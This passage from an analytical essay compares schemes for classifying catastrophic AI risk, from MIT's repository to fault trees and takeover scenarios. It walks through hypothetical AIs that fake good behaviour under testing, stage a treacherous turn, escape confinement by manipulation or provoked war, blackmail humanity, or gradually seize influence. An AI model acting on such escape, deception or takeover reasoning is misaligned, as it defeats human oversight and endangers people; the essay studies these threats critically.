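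The choice of documents has changed the results. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the first release attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI and 34 per cent to humans. By 2026 the gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to four. The repository contains no information on how likely or severe any risk is, so this change does not mean that AI had become less dangerous relative to people.

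The selection also leaves out much of the early work on superintelligence. The team excluded book chapters, and 93 per cent of the documents date from after 2020. The 74 documents include Yampolskiy's paper, Critch and Russell's paper, and the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not the schemes of Yudkowsky, Bostrom, or Turchin and Denkenberger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They rated the likelihood and severity of 24 kinds of risk from the repository's second classification, which sorts by type of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*,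 a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is far below anything Bostrom would call existential.

The experts' priorities differ sharply from how often each risk appears in the repository. MIT Sloan lists competitive pressure among the five risks that the experts thought most likely to cause the most severe harm, but it makes up only about 1 per cent of the entries. Authors may need only one entry to describe a race between developers, however important they think it is.

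Reported incidents are a third kind of evidence, and they bear on Yampolskiy's claim about malice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* applies the three questions to a public database of AI incidents and classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. The Initiative's *incident timeline* shows that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. These figures are rough because people submit the reports voluntarily and a language model classifies them.

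The incident reports support Yampolskiy's concern about people who use AI to do harm, but not his emphasis on malevolent design. The deliberate incidents are mostly fraud, scams and manipulation, often with fake videos, and the people responsible generally did not need an AI built to be malevolent. Only 2 per cent of all incidents are classed as "before deployment". In the repository, too, deliberate human harm after deployment is the most common combination, at 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before deployment. However, the incident reports would not include undiscovered sabotage, and no record of present-day incidents can show what a malicious builder could do with a superintelligence.

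### Where the repository puts loss of control

The repository has no separate class for superintelligence. Its classification by type of harm began as a scheme for language models, with six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. None of them covered an AI that fails or pursues the wrong goal without a malicious user, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

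Most of the failures Yudkowsky and Bostrom described belong in one part of this area, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This part covers AI at or above human level that escapes control, resists being switched off, or hides its goals until it is strong enough to act. About half of the documents mention this kind of risk, but it accounts for only 7 per cent of the entries.

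The team originally put dangerous abilities, such as deception and hacking, in the same class as bad goals. They later separated the two because people can also misuse these abilities, and an AI can have them without having bad goals. A takeover by a superintelligence needs both the abilities and the goals, so it could go in either class, and the coders had to pick the more relevant one.

A slower loss of control, in which people gradually hand their decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, belongs in a different area, human-computer interaction, under "loss of human agency and autonomy". Harm from interactions among several AIs has its own class, which appears in 7 per cent of the documents. The class for the welfare of AIs, the closest match for mind crime, appears in 3 per cent.

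For these risks, the original question of who causes the harm is much easier to answer than the question of when. Where an AI pursues its own goals, authors name the AI as the cause in 74 per cent of the entries, and in about half they describe the harm as both caused by the AI and intentional. But they give no single time in 48 per cent of these entries, compared with 25 per cent across the whole repository. Yampolskiy had the same trouble with self-improving AI, even though his grid was designed for such systems.

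The lack of a severity measure is also a bigger problem here than elsewhere. Entries about a chatbot that games its reward and a superintelligence that exterminates humanity can have the same class and weight. A company that uses the classes as a checklist would be reminded to consider conflicting goals, but it would need another source to learn how powerful an AI must be before those goals threaten everyone.

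## Sorting by the AI's power and by who acts

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI failures along two axes. One is the AI's power, which affects how much harm it can do if it has the wrong goals. The other is agency, meaning who or what causes the catastrophe. Their scheme grew out of *A Map*, a diagram that Turchin posted online in 2015. The diagram placed failures at three points: before an AI starts to improve itself, while it is breaking out and taking over, and after it has won.

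### Eight stages and ten kinds of agency

The 2018 version divides the AI's rise into eight stages:

1. Present-day narrow AI, which can play games or drive cars
2. "Robotic brains" with some command of language, in machines such as military drones and home robots
3. Human-level AI, which starts to improve itself, probably with its makers' help
4. The treacherous turn
5. "Jailed" AI, which has turned against its makers but has not escaped
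6. "Hidden" AI, which is loose on the internet but too weak to take over
7. Singleton AI
8. "Galactic" AI, which has spread through space

Stages 3 to 6 make up "young AI", and the last two are "mature AI".

Three of the ten kinds of agency are human: error, terror, and "rational" risk-taking, as when the owner of an AI company accepts a small chance of disaster for profit. "Rational" is in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same kind of risk. If 100 companies each independently accepted a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent.

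The fourth kind is a bug in the AI itself. Three more concern the relationship between an AI and people: the AI may not share human values at all, may have misunderstood them, or may faithfully serve malevolent people. The next kind is interactions among many agents, such as arms races. The last two, which involve no agency, are harmful results from a mere tool or "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions) and the absence or inaction of AI.

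This reduced version merges the ten columns into five and gives one example for each:

| Stage | People | AI's bugs | AI's relationship with people | Many agents | No agency | Filled cells (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Accident in critical infrastructure | | | Unemployment | AI speeds up work on other weapons | 5 |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army | Self-improving ransomware | | Economy that does not need humans | Super-addictive drug | 7 |
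| Human-level AI | | | | Robots replace humans | Non-sentient simulations replace humans | 2 |
| Treacherous turn | | | AI kills humans to dominate the world | | | 2 |
| Jailed AI | | | AI causes a catastrophe to escape | | | 1 |
| Hidden AI | | | AI uses human atoms as material | | | 1 |
| Singleton AI | | AI halts | Paperclip maximizer | Cold war between two AIs | "Ignorant" AI | 6 |
| Galactic AI | | Philosophical problems | | Attack by an alien AI | | 2 |

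In Turchin and Denkenberger's full table, 26 of the 80 cells have an entry. The three human columns are full for both stages of narrow AI and empty for all six later stages, although people could still cause failures at those stages. A company that rushed a human-level AI into use would be taking a "rational" risk, and a programmer who mistyped its goal would be making a human error. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that faults in programming an AI's agency can count as human error, but they treat an AI with full agency as an agent in its own right, so the empty cells reflect a decision about whom to hold responsible.

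Some of the filled cells are also odd. The cold war between two AIs is in the singleton row, although a world with two rival AIs has no singleton. "Non-sentient simulations replace humans" is in the column for absent or inactive AI, although the scenario needs very advanced technology to copy people's minds into computers.

The agency axis is hard to apply consistently. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it. They use the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car as an example of human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. Later they use the same crash to argue that the software needed to recognise pedestrians better. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a well-documented accident can be assigned to two different contributors, people are unlikely to agree on how to classify hypothetical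 ones.

### Young AI

A young AI is slightly more capable than people and is improving itself, but its makers could still switch it off and a rival could still overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that its final goal would hardly affect its behaviour at this stage. An AI that wants paperclips, one that wants smiles and one that wants to help people must all survive to achieve their goals, so all three would seek resources and ways to defend themselves. The benevolent AI would choose a gentler route to power only if doing so did not endanger its eventual success.

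Time pressure and limited ability could force a young AI to use crude methods. A more advanced AI with its own microscopic machines could probably take over without killing anyone. A young one might have to provoke a nuclear war, make a simple biological weapon or release a computer virus that takes control of robots. While still confined, it might stage a war so that its operators would release it to help them fight. After escaping, it might kill everyone to get rid of the people hunting it and the teams building its rivals. An AI with a poor grasp of human psychology might also kill everyone to make the world easier to predict.

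Turchin and Denkenberger expect the risk to peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before one or more AIs gain global power. If they are right, the most dangerous AI may be moderately powerful. A designer who relied only on giving the AI a good final goal would have little protection during this period.

The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because they also say that a young AI may need human labour and that an AI working with its owners has an advantage over one that must hide and fight. An AI that cannot yet run power stations would be foolish to kill the people who do. It would usually do better to cooperate until it was much stronger. Crude violence makes most sense for an AI that can no longer wait, perhaps because its makers have discovered its goal or a rival is about to overtake it.

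They make a similar claim about blackmail. A benevolent AI might build a doomsday weapon and threaten humanity with it, even if it expected to have to use the weapon 99 times out of 100, provided that it valued victory highly enough. Let *V* be the value it places on victory, *L* the loss from human extinction, and *p* its chance of winning without the threat. If failure without the threat costs nothing, blackmail is worthwhile only when:

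0.01*V* − 0.99*L* > *pV*

Since *L* is positive, *p* must be below 1 per cent, however large *V* is. A benevolent AI with more than a 1 per cent chance of winning peacefully would have no reason to make the threat.

### Seven days apart

How much time pressure a young AI faces depends on how close its rivals are. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about 100 teams were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can reason across a wide range of fields. They assumed that all the teams would succeed within two years of one another, at evenly spaced times. Two years is 730 days, so the gap between one success and the next would be:

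730 ÷ 100 ≈ 7 days

They thought a week might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, because a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. If so, several AIs would take off at once, with chaotic results.

The number of teams was reasonable. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) found 70 projects active in 2017 and 72 in 2020, the latter a lower bound. But the largest project had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, so they seem unlikely to all finish within the same two years. Turchin and Denkenberger counted only about ten main players. Ten teams spread evenly over two years would finish 73 days apart, and three would finish about eight months apart.

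The teams are also unlikely to finish at even intervals. If the finish dates of 100 teams followed a bell curve, with typically two years between the first and the last, consecutive teams in the middle would finish less than four days apart on average. But the average gap between the first and second teams would be about seven weeks, because few teams would finish very early. That gap matters most for whether one AI can win outright.

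The dates would not be independent either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows the others that it can be done and they rush to reproduce it, shortening the leader's advantage. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the first to move may provoke a rival to launch a system before it is ready. They cite the telephone patent and the race to bring back samples from the Moon, where competitors were only hours apart.

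According to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models within an hour of each other in February 2026. This is only rough evidence that the two companies had reached the same ability at the same time, because companies choose when to release a model.

Measurements of ability suggest longer leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on an index of many benchmarks changed 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically held the top place for about seven weeks. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that in 2026 the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. None of these released models had reached the rapid self-improvement that the estimate concerns, but the figures make a lead of weeks or months more plausible than one of seven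 days.

Whether such a lead would be enough depends on how fast the AI improves. If its ability doubled every week, a seven-day lead would make it twice as capable as its nearest rival, and a seven-week lead would make it 128 times as capable. If its ability doubled once a year, a seven-week lead would make it only about 10 per cent more capable. The seven-day estimate is therefore not enough to determine whether one AI would win or several would compete.

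### Wars between AIs

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected the first AI to improve very quickly and to have a long lead over the next. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if either expectation is wrong, several AIs may become powerful at the same time. They might share the world peacefully, or fight until one of them or a small group won. They could fight through hacking or economic attrition, but a war with physical weapons would be the most dangerous for people. People could die as bystanders, much as a nuclear war between two powers could cause famine in neutral countries.

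If AI developed more slowly, AIs might merge with existing states and inherit their borders and disputes. A war could then start over a dispute that began long before AI.

If an AI cares about people, its rivals could threaten them to gain leverage over it. For example, an AI indifferent to humanity might threaten to release a deadly virus unless a friendly AI surrendered. The threat would be useless against an AI that didn't care whether people lived. Successfully giving an AI good values would therefore protect people from that AI but give its rivals a reason to take people hostage.

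Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine conflict between benevolent AIs. One might care only about humans and the other about every living thing on Earth. Or one might want to protect people's freedom, while the other wanted to impose a paradise on everyone. Humanity might be fine under either AI alone but not survive a war between them. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such a conflict to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation. Yudkowsky's schemes don't cover this case, because both AIs could meet their designers' standards.

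The usual objection to predictions of war between AIs is that very intelligent agents would see that war is wasteful and make a deal. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have suggested that AIs could show each other their source code and agree on a combined set of goals. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could fake its code. That is a serious problem for a deal based on trust, but two AIs could still divide territory or resources in ways that each could check. The argument that AIs would fight is strongest when neither can verify the other's actions and whoever strikes first gains a large advantage.

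### An AI that stops

If a world depends on a singleton AI and the AI stops working, power stations, brain implants and defences against other AIs might all fail together. Military robots might carry on without supervision. The more useful the AI had been, the more damage its absence would do, so this danger applies even to an AI with perfect goals.

Turchin and Denkenberger list several technical causes of failure. An AI that keeps rewriting its code may introduce a new bug each time, and it may lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. A mistake by its first programmers may have no effect until the AI is far more complex. An AI might also create and test a successor, which could resist when the AI decides to delete it. If an AI were spread across the galaxy, messages would take too long to arrive for the centre to stop a distant part from rebelling.

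One philosophical cause of failure in *A Map*, credited to a Russian-language blog, is that a sufficiently capable AI will finish any task in a finite time and then stop. Turchin noted the objection that many goals, such as keeping people safe, have no end. He also suggested that a paperclip maximizer might come to believe that everything possible already exists, so the number of paperclips is infinite and it can do nothing to change that number. He presented this only as an illustration of how such reasoning might go.

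Another argument starts from the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. An AI might realise that it cannot prove its goal from any observation, decide that the goal is arbitrary and give up. In *A Map*, Turchin argued that pain, instinct and emotion keep people going when they have no logical reason to, whereas an AI with access to its own code could simplify its goals until none were left.

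This doesn't follow for the kind of agent Bostrom describes. An AI whose final goal is to count sand does not need proof that counting sand is worthwhile, and stopping would leave sand uncounted. It would give up only if it also wanted its goals to have a justification. The argument is more plausible for an AI designed to revise its goals, such as one that tries to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Turchin and Denkenberger single out that design as especially vulnerable.

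They also conclude from Alan Turing's halting problem that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This overstates Turing's result, which is that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still prove that particular programs will stop or run forever, and engineers can design a system so that one part takes over when another fails. Turchin and Denkenberger consider halting at a late stage improbable.

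### Catastrophe without AI

The table's last column includes disasters that a powerful AI could have prevented. For example, thousands of people might gain the tools to make new diseases before anyone had an AI that could control the danger. The column also covers an AI that exists but does not help. It might make sure that people could never build a second AI, leave for space, and then block the sunlight with a huge structure around the Sun, without caring what happened on Earth. This is probably what "ignorant" AI means in the table.

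Any decision about whether to build superintelligence should account for the harm from delay, but it is strange to call that harm an AI failure. Suppose other technologies carried a yearly 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, which a safe AI would remove. Waiting 50 years would then add a risk of about 5 per cent. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. A table that lists delay as a catastrophe shows the added risk but not this possible benefit.

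### Exclusions and orphaned risks

Because Turchin and Denkenberger count only extinction and the end of civilization as catastrophes, they exclude s-risks, mind crime, the distortion of human values, harm to alien civilizations and technological unemployment. But their table has a cell for unemployment, and they also discuss an evil AI that tortures people and a well-meaning one that makes them happier but less human. They collected dangers from many authors, and some of those dangers did not fit their definition.

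The collection was partly meant to bring back "orphaned" risks that researchers had stopped discussing. Its main examples of neglected dangers are young AI, wars between AIs, halting, and viruses equipped with narrow AI. It describes a virus that would read someone's email and write a convincing message to a colleague, perhaps offering a new version of an article. Another might use its ransom money to pay people to spread it and add new features. Neither would need general intelligence, and methods for giving a superintelligence good goals would not stop them.

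Researchers are not always wrong to neglect an idea, however. They may drop it because it is unfashionable, or because they have examined it and found it weak. Viruses that use AI clearly deserved more attention than they were getting in 2018, while the argument that an AI will stop because it cannot justify its goals may have deserved to be neglected. A classification can keep both ideas available, but researchers still have to judge them.

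Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately left some dangers from narrow AI out of the table because the details might give terrorists ideas. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an empty cell in the narrow AI part of the table means that nobody has thought of a case or that somebody decided not to publish it.

### The ladder in 2026

The dates in the scheme come mostly from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Robotic brains could appear as early as 2024, human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061, and the singleton is dated 2100. About one researcher in ten expected human-level AI as early as 2023.

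AI seems to have reached the third stage, which begins with self-improvement assisted by human creators, about 35 years before the middle estimate. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, reports Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90 per cent. By the middle of that month, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 days for every human working day. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, in early 2027.

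The later stages need not follow within weeks. Sullivan also found that the time between entirely new flagship models had changed little during 2026 at either company, although Anthropic was releasing cheaper and more specialised versions more often. Even if AI does a large share of the research, experiments, computers or human decisions can still slow the process enough to keep it from becoming explosively fast.

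A bigger problem is that today's systems do not fit at a single level. Understanding AI reported that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which puts it far above most people in mathematics. Yet by Anthropic's figures, it led only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August. The ranking of the best models also depends on the task. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 beat its predecessors at almost everything Anthropic tested but lost to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of automating work.

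If an analyst records only whether an AI is above or below human level in five fields (hacking, persuasion, biology, AI research and controlling robots), there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations. An AI that gains these abilities one at a time passes through only six of those combinations, from none to all five, and different AIs may gain the abilities in different orders. An AI that excels at biology and one that excels at hacking might surpass humans in the same number of fields, but they would need different safeguards.

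The ladder works better if an intelligence explosion raises all abilities at about the same time, as in the baseline story. Even then, its rungs measure different things. "Human-level" describes ability, the treacherous turn is an event, "jailed" and "hidden" describe where the AI is, and "singleton" describes how much it controls. A very capable AI could remain jailed while a weak one escapes. Separate records of an AI's abilities, its access to the outside world and its behaviour towards its makers would be less simple than the ladder but would describe current systems more accurately.

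### Lists without a dividing question

*The main sources of AI risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) avoids these problems by putting the dangers in a numbered list without dividing them into categories. Its entries include too little time for safety work, wrongly learned goals and value drift. Dai wrote the original 26 entries, and additions up to August 2021 brought the total to 35. The list was meant to be complete enough that if none of its entries came true, most of the existential risk from AI would have been avoided.

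A list can easily include a risk that fits no category. One reader of this list suggested two more risks, the possibility that a group with a narrow range of values would end up controlling AI, and the difficulty of making many AIs serve many people even if researchers knew how to make one AI serve one person. Adding them didn't require redesigning a table or agreeing on whether they were failures of the AI or of its owners.

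Dai acknowledged that the entries are not separate alternatives. A single catastrophe could involve four of them if a race between companies left too little time for safety work, which led to an AI with the wrong goals, which then made a treacherous turn. If someone gave each of 35 independent entries a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 30 per cent. If the list instead described seven independent dangers in five ways each, and each danger had a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be about 7 per cent.

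The same problem affects Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that the number of failure modes suggests there are more to come. An author can always get a larger number by dividing the same danger more finely. Their other conclusion, that no single safeguard can prevent all these catastrophes, is stronger because it depends on how different the dangers are rather than how many there are.

An essay from January 2026 lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and illustrates each with cases from history, business or biology. Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, for instance, shows how testing can reward a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Such examples can make the list more persuasive by helping readers imagine each danger, but they do not make the categories clearer. Cancer appears under both the pursuit of power and deception, and factory farming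 under both destructive competition and large-scale suffering, so readers cannot tell from the examples whether two headings describe different dangers or two aspects of the same one.

A long list is also hard to use. In a later comment under *The main sources of AI risk*, a maintainer suggested replacing the list with another format, perhaps "a gigantic venn diagram". A complete Venn diagram of 35 overlapping categories would need 2^35 regions, or about 34 billion.

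## Sorting by the route to loss of control

Barrett and Baum's fault tree traces how one AI could gain power over humanity. Unlike a list of 35 dangers, it shows which ones have to happen together and which could cause a catastrophe alone, because every junction is an AND or an OR. Later schemes also cover groups of AIs and societies that hand over power gradually.

### The fault tree

The disaster at the top of a fault tree is its "top event". For Barrett and Baum, this is a global catastrophe that a superintelligence causes. Two things have to happen: the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and it acts unsafely. Each depends on three of the tree's six conditions:

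| To gain the advantage | To act unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | People fail to make its goals safe |
| People build a seed AI | It does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

The lower levels have more ORs because most of these conditions could come about in several ways. The seed AI might match humans at everything, or it might be good at AI research and poor at most other things. It might also be a complete emulation of a human brain, which has an AND of its own because someone has to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it.

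The tree also shows where safeguards could help. Enhancing people's abilities, for example, might let them keep up with a slow takeoff, but not with one that is over before anyone can intervene.

Barrett and Baum list four types of safety measure that builders could put into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. They join these with a gate marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one working measure would be enough. Settling this would matter far more than refining estimates of how likely each measure is to fail. For example, if each measure has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing and one working measure is enough, the chance that all four fail is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. If the AI needs all four, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent.

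Their account of containment has the same problem, but no question mark. In one sentence, containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the measures that confine a finished superintelligence fail. In the next, it fails only if both do. The second version fits their definition better, because an AI that never takes off does not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Independent and dependent routes

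If the events under an AND are independent, the chance of all of them is the product of their probabilities. For an OR, it is easier to work out the chance that none of the events happens and subtract it from 1. As an illustration, take five independent routes to catastrophe with a 5 per cent chance each:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

The chance of at least one is therefore about 23 per cent. It changes if the routes depend on one another:

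| Relationship between the five routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Each rules out the others | 25% |
| Independent | 23% |
| One shared cause | 10% |
| All happen or none do | 5% |

The shared cause in the third row could be a race in which companies neglect safety. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a race. If it happens, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring, and without it none of them can occur. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but all of the risk is now in the futures where the race happens.

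Dependence has the opposite effect on an AND gate. If six conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of occurring, all six occur 1.6 per cent of the time when they are independent, but 50 per cent of the time when they always occur together. Anyone who assumes independence throughout a fault tree may therefore overestimate the probabilities at OR gates and underestimate those at AND gates.

Critics often object, much as Pinker did, that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of events. Sotala replies in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI could gain a decisive advantage by several routes, and people would have to block them all. Both can be right, because a catastrophe can require several steps even if one of them, such as gaining power, can happen in several ways. For example, if five routes together gave an AI a 23 per cent chance of gaining power, and it had an independent 50 per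 cent chance of then acting unsafely, the chance of catastrophe would be about 11 per cent. Sotala also points out that the routes can reinforce one another, so they are not independent.

### Putting numbers on the tree

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, supplied some, using a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They set three of the six conditions to 1 and estimated what each man's arguments implied for the others:

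| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Part of the disagreement is about the treacherous turn. Goertzel expects an AI with bad goals to reveal them before it can lie well enough to hide them, an event Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". On containment, they gave this view 90 per cent of the weight, partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to fool people with elaborate lies. Combined with their weights for the other two conditions, this gave a chance of catastrophe of about 25 per cent.

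The reason for that 90 per cent has since weakened. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites evidence that AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time. But giving Bostrom's view the 90 per cent instead would raise the total only to about 29 per cent, because the two estimates for containment are close.

The total is a weak forecast. Baum and colleagues made the estimates with little effort, as an illustration, and thought 25 per cent was probably too high because it assumes that someone will certainly build a seed AI. The model is more useful for showing how a safeguard can lower one risk while raising another. Strong confinement makes escape less likely, but it may also cut the AI off from the people whose values it is supposed to learn. If confinement reduced the chance of escape from 0.6 to 0.4 but raised the chance of bad goals from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of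 the two would rise slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32.

Lohn doubts that a single probability suits this kind of question. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the evidence supports a star on one face in six (Lohn calls this "belief"), but as many as four in six could have one ("plausibility"). Someone who guesses from the three visible faces would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. Similarly, an expert might give a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe with strong evidence on both sides or with hardly any. The figures for Bostrom and Goertzel are closer to the second case.

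*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes event trees, which work forwards from an initial accident, unlike fault trees, and branch according to whether each safety system works. An event tree would suit people who had just discovered that an AI had escaped, because they would care more about what could still stop it than about how it got out. According to the paper, existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on acceptable risk.

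### Sotala's five variables

An AI must gain complete dominance to reach the single top event in Barrett and Baum's tree. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) requires only a "major strategic advantage", meaning that an AI has the means to do serious damage to human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. This lower threshold includes an AI that destroys both humanity and itself, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated the world.

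Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sets out five variables:

| Variable | Possible answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Level of advantage | Decisive, major | 2 |
| Threshold for turning against people | Anywhere from very low to very high | – |
| Source of capability | Hardware overhang, speed explosion, intelligence explosion, collective takeoff, biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation, another crucial ability, gradual shift in power | 9 |
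| Way to autonomy | Escape by manipulating people or through a technical weakness; release for profit, for crime, on ethical grounds, in desperation, because people think it is harmless, or because they trust its values; confined but effectively in control | 9 |
| Number of AIs | One, several | 2 |

In a hardware overhang, computers already have much more power than existing software can use, so the first good program for general intelligence could run as thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, then run on it and design the next generation sooner.

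The table gives 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations without the threshold, or 648 if the threshold can be only "low" or "high".

Rivals can lower the threshold, which is the capability at which an AI stops cooperating. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over now. In a year it would have a 60 per cent chance, but there is a 75 per cent chance that a rival will ruin its plans before then. Waiting therefore gives it only a 15 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.6), so it does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Even a failed attempt could kill millions. Turchin and Denkenberger expected a young AI to face the same time pressure.

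An AI with a "crucial ability" could threaten the world without being superintelligent. For example, it might be excellent at designing diseases and mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the defences it faced, so the same AI might be dangerous one year but not the next if governments had improved their vaccines.

The number of AIs can also affect the outcome. *The Polarity Problem* gives a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes full control, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good ruler. If there are 1,000 AIs, about 100 will probably share humanity's values. Whether that is safer depends on whether those 100 could protect people from the other 900.

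### Two scenarios, and whether the table is a classification

Sotala combines the variables into four example scenarios. In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows the recommendations of an AI that officially only gives strategic advice. The advice makes the company more powerful and its actions more questionable, and code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other AI projects. Nobody tries to contain the AI, so it never needs to escape, and Google ends up as the dominant world power.

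In "The gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AIs because they benefit from doing so. People know this is risky, but by the time the AIs make all the decisions, people depend on them too much to take back control. Sotala classifies these AIs as having only a major advantage, but AIs that make every decision seem to have a decisive one, so another analyst could easily classify the scenario differently.

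A table that generates scenarios is still a classification if people can also use it to sort existing cases, by answering each of its questions about a case. Sotala's mostly works this way, much like the scheme for software flaws that Howard and Longstaff describe. But more than one answer to the same question can apply, since an AI might use both a hardware overhang and a talent for hacking. If an analyst could choose any combination of the nine sources, that question would have 511 possible answers instead of nine, and the whole table would have 18,396 combinations. That is far too many classes for counting cases, and some of them make little sense.

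The table is more useful for finding gaps in a safety plan. Only two of the nine ways to autonomy involve an escape, so developers who only secure their laboratory would have no protection against the other seven, in which people release the AI or do whatever it recommends. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) addresses this side of the problem by concentrating on factors outside the AI, including what people intend to use it for and where they deploy it. It takes this approach because researchers still know little about how an AI's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

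None of the five variables describes the AI's goals. Two AIs could gain power in the same way and use it for completely different purposes, so the table has to be combined with a classification of goals.

### Christiano's two failures

Sotala treats a gradual shift in power as one of nine sources of capability. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes two kinds of failure that happen during such a shift. In both, people deploy AI widely before they know how to make it try to do what they want.

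The first route begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. Machine learning is good at finding ways to improve a number, so an AI that runs the force might at first lower the count by reducing crime, and later by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, they would need AI to find the faults, and they would have to judge that AI by something measurable too.

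In the failure Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people gradually lose the ability to influence where society is going. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and any state that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily. The category is related to Bostrom's earlier "whimper", from 2002.

The second failure, "going out with a bang", involves AIs that seek influence for themselves. Like an AI preparing a treacherous turn, they would perform well in tests, so training would keep them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such AIs. Instrumental convergence suggests they might be common, but training changes systems a little at a time, so it might produce roughly the right goals before an AI was sophisticated enough to fake them.

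Influence-seeking AIs would be useful and well behaved until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a series of failures, each making the next more likely. Societies have recovered from past disasters, but after this one the influence-seeking AIs would still be there. Humans could also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

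The slow failure can create the conditions for the sudden one, so the two are not mutually exclusive. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai argued that the risk takes too many forms for any one story to cover most of it. Dai added examples such as propaganda so effective that it drives everyone insane, and AI-run companies that merge until one AI controls a whole economy. Christiano replied that some of these would make the two failures worse and that others were separate problems.

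Another reader objected that the post gave the impression of a takeover without force. A gradual loss of control could still end in violence, because if AIs controlled the robots and weapons, people who tried to take back control would face an army they could not beat.

### Seven takeover scenarios compared

By 2021 there were enough of these scenarios to cause confusion. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven of them using three main variables: whether AI's abilities increase suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and what is wrong with the AI's goals.

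| Scenario | Progress | AIs | What they pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | A badly chosen objective, or an unrelated goal from training |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Production in their own industries |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Measures close to what people want |
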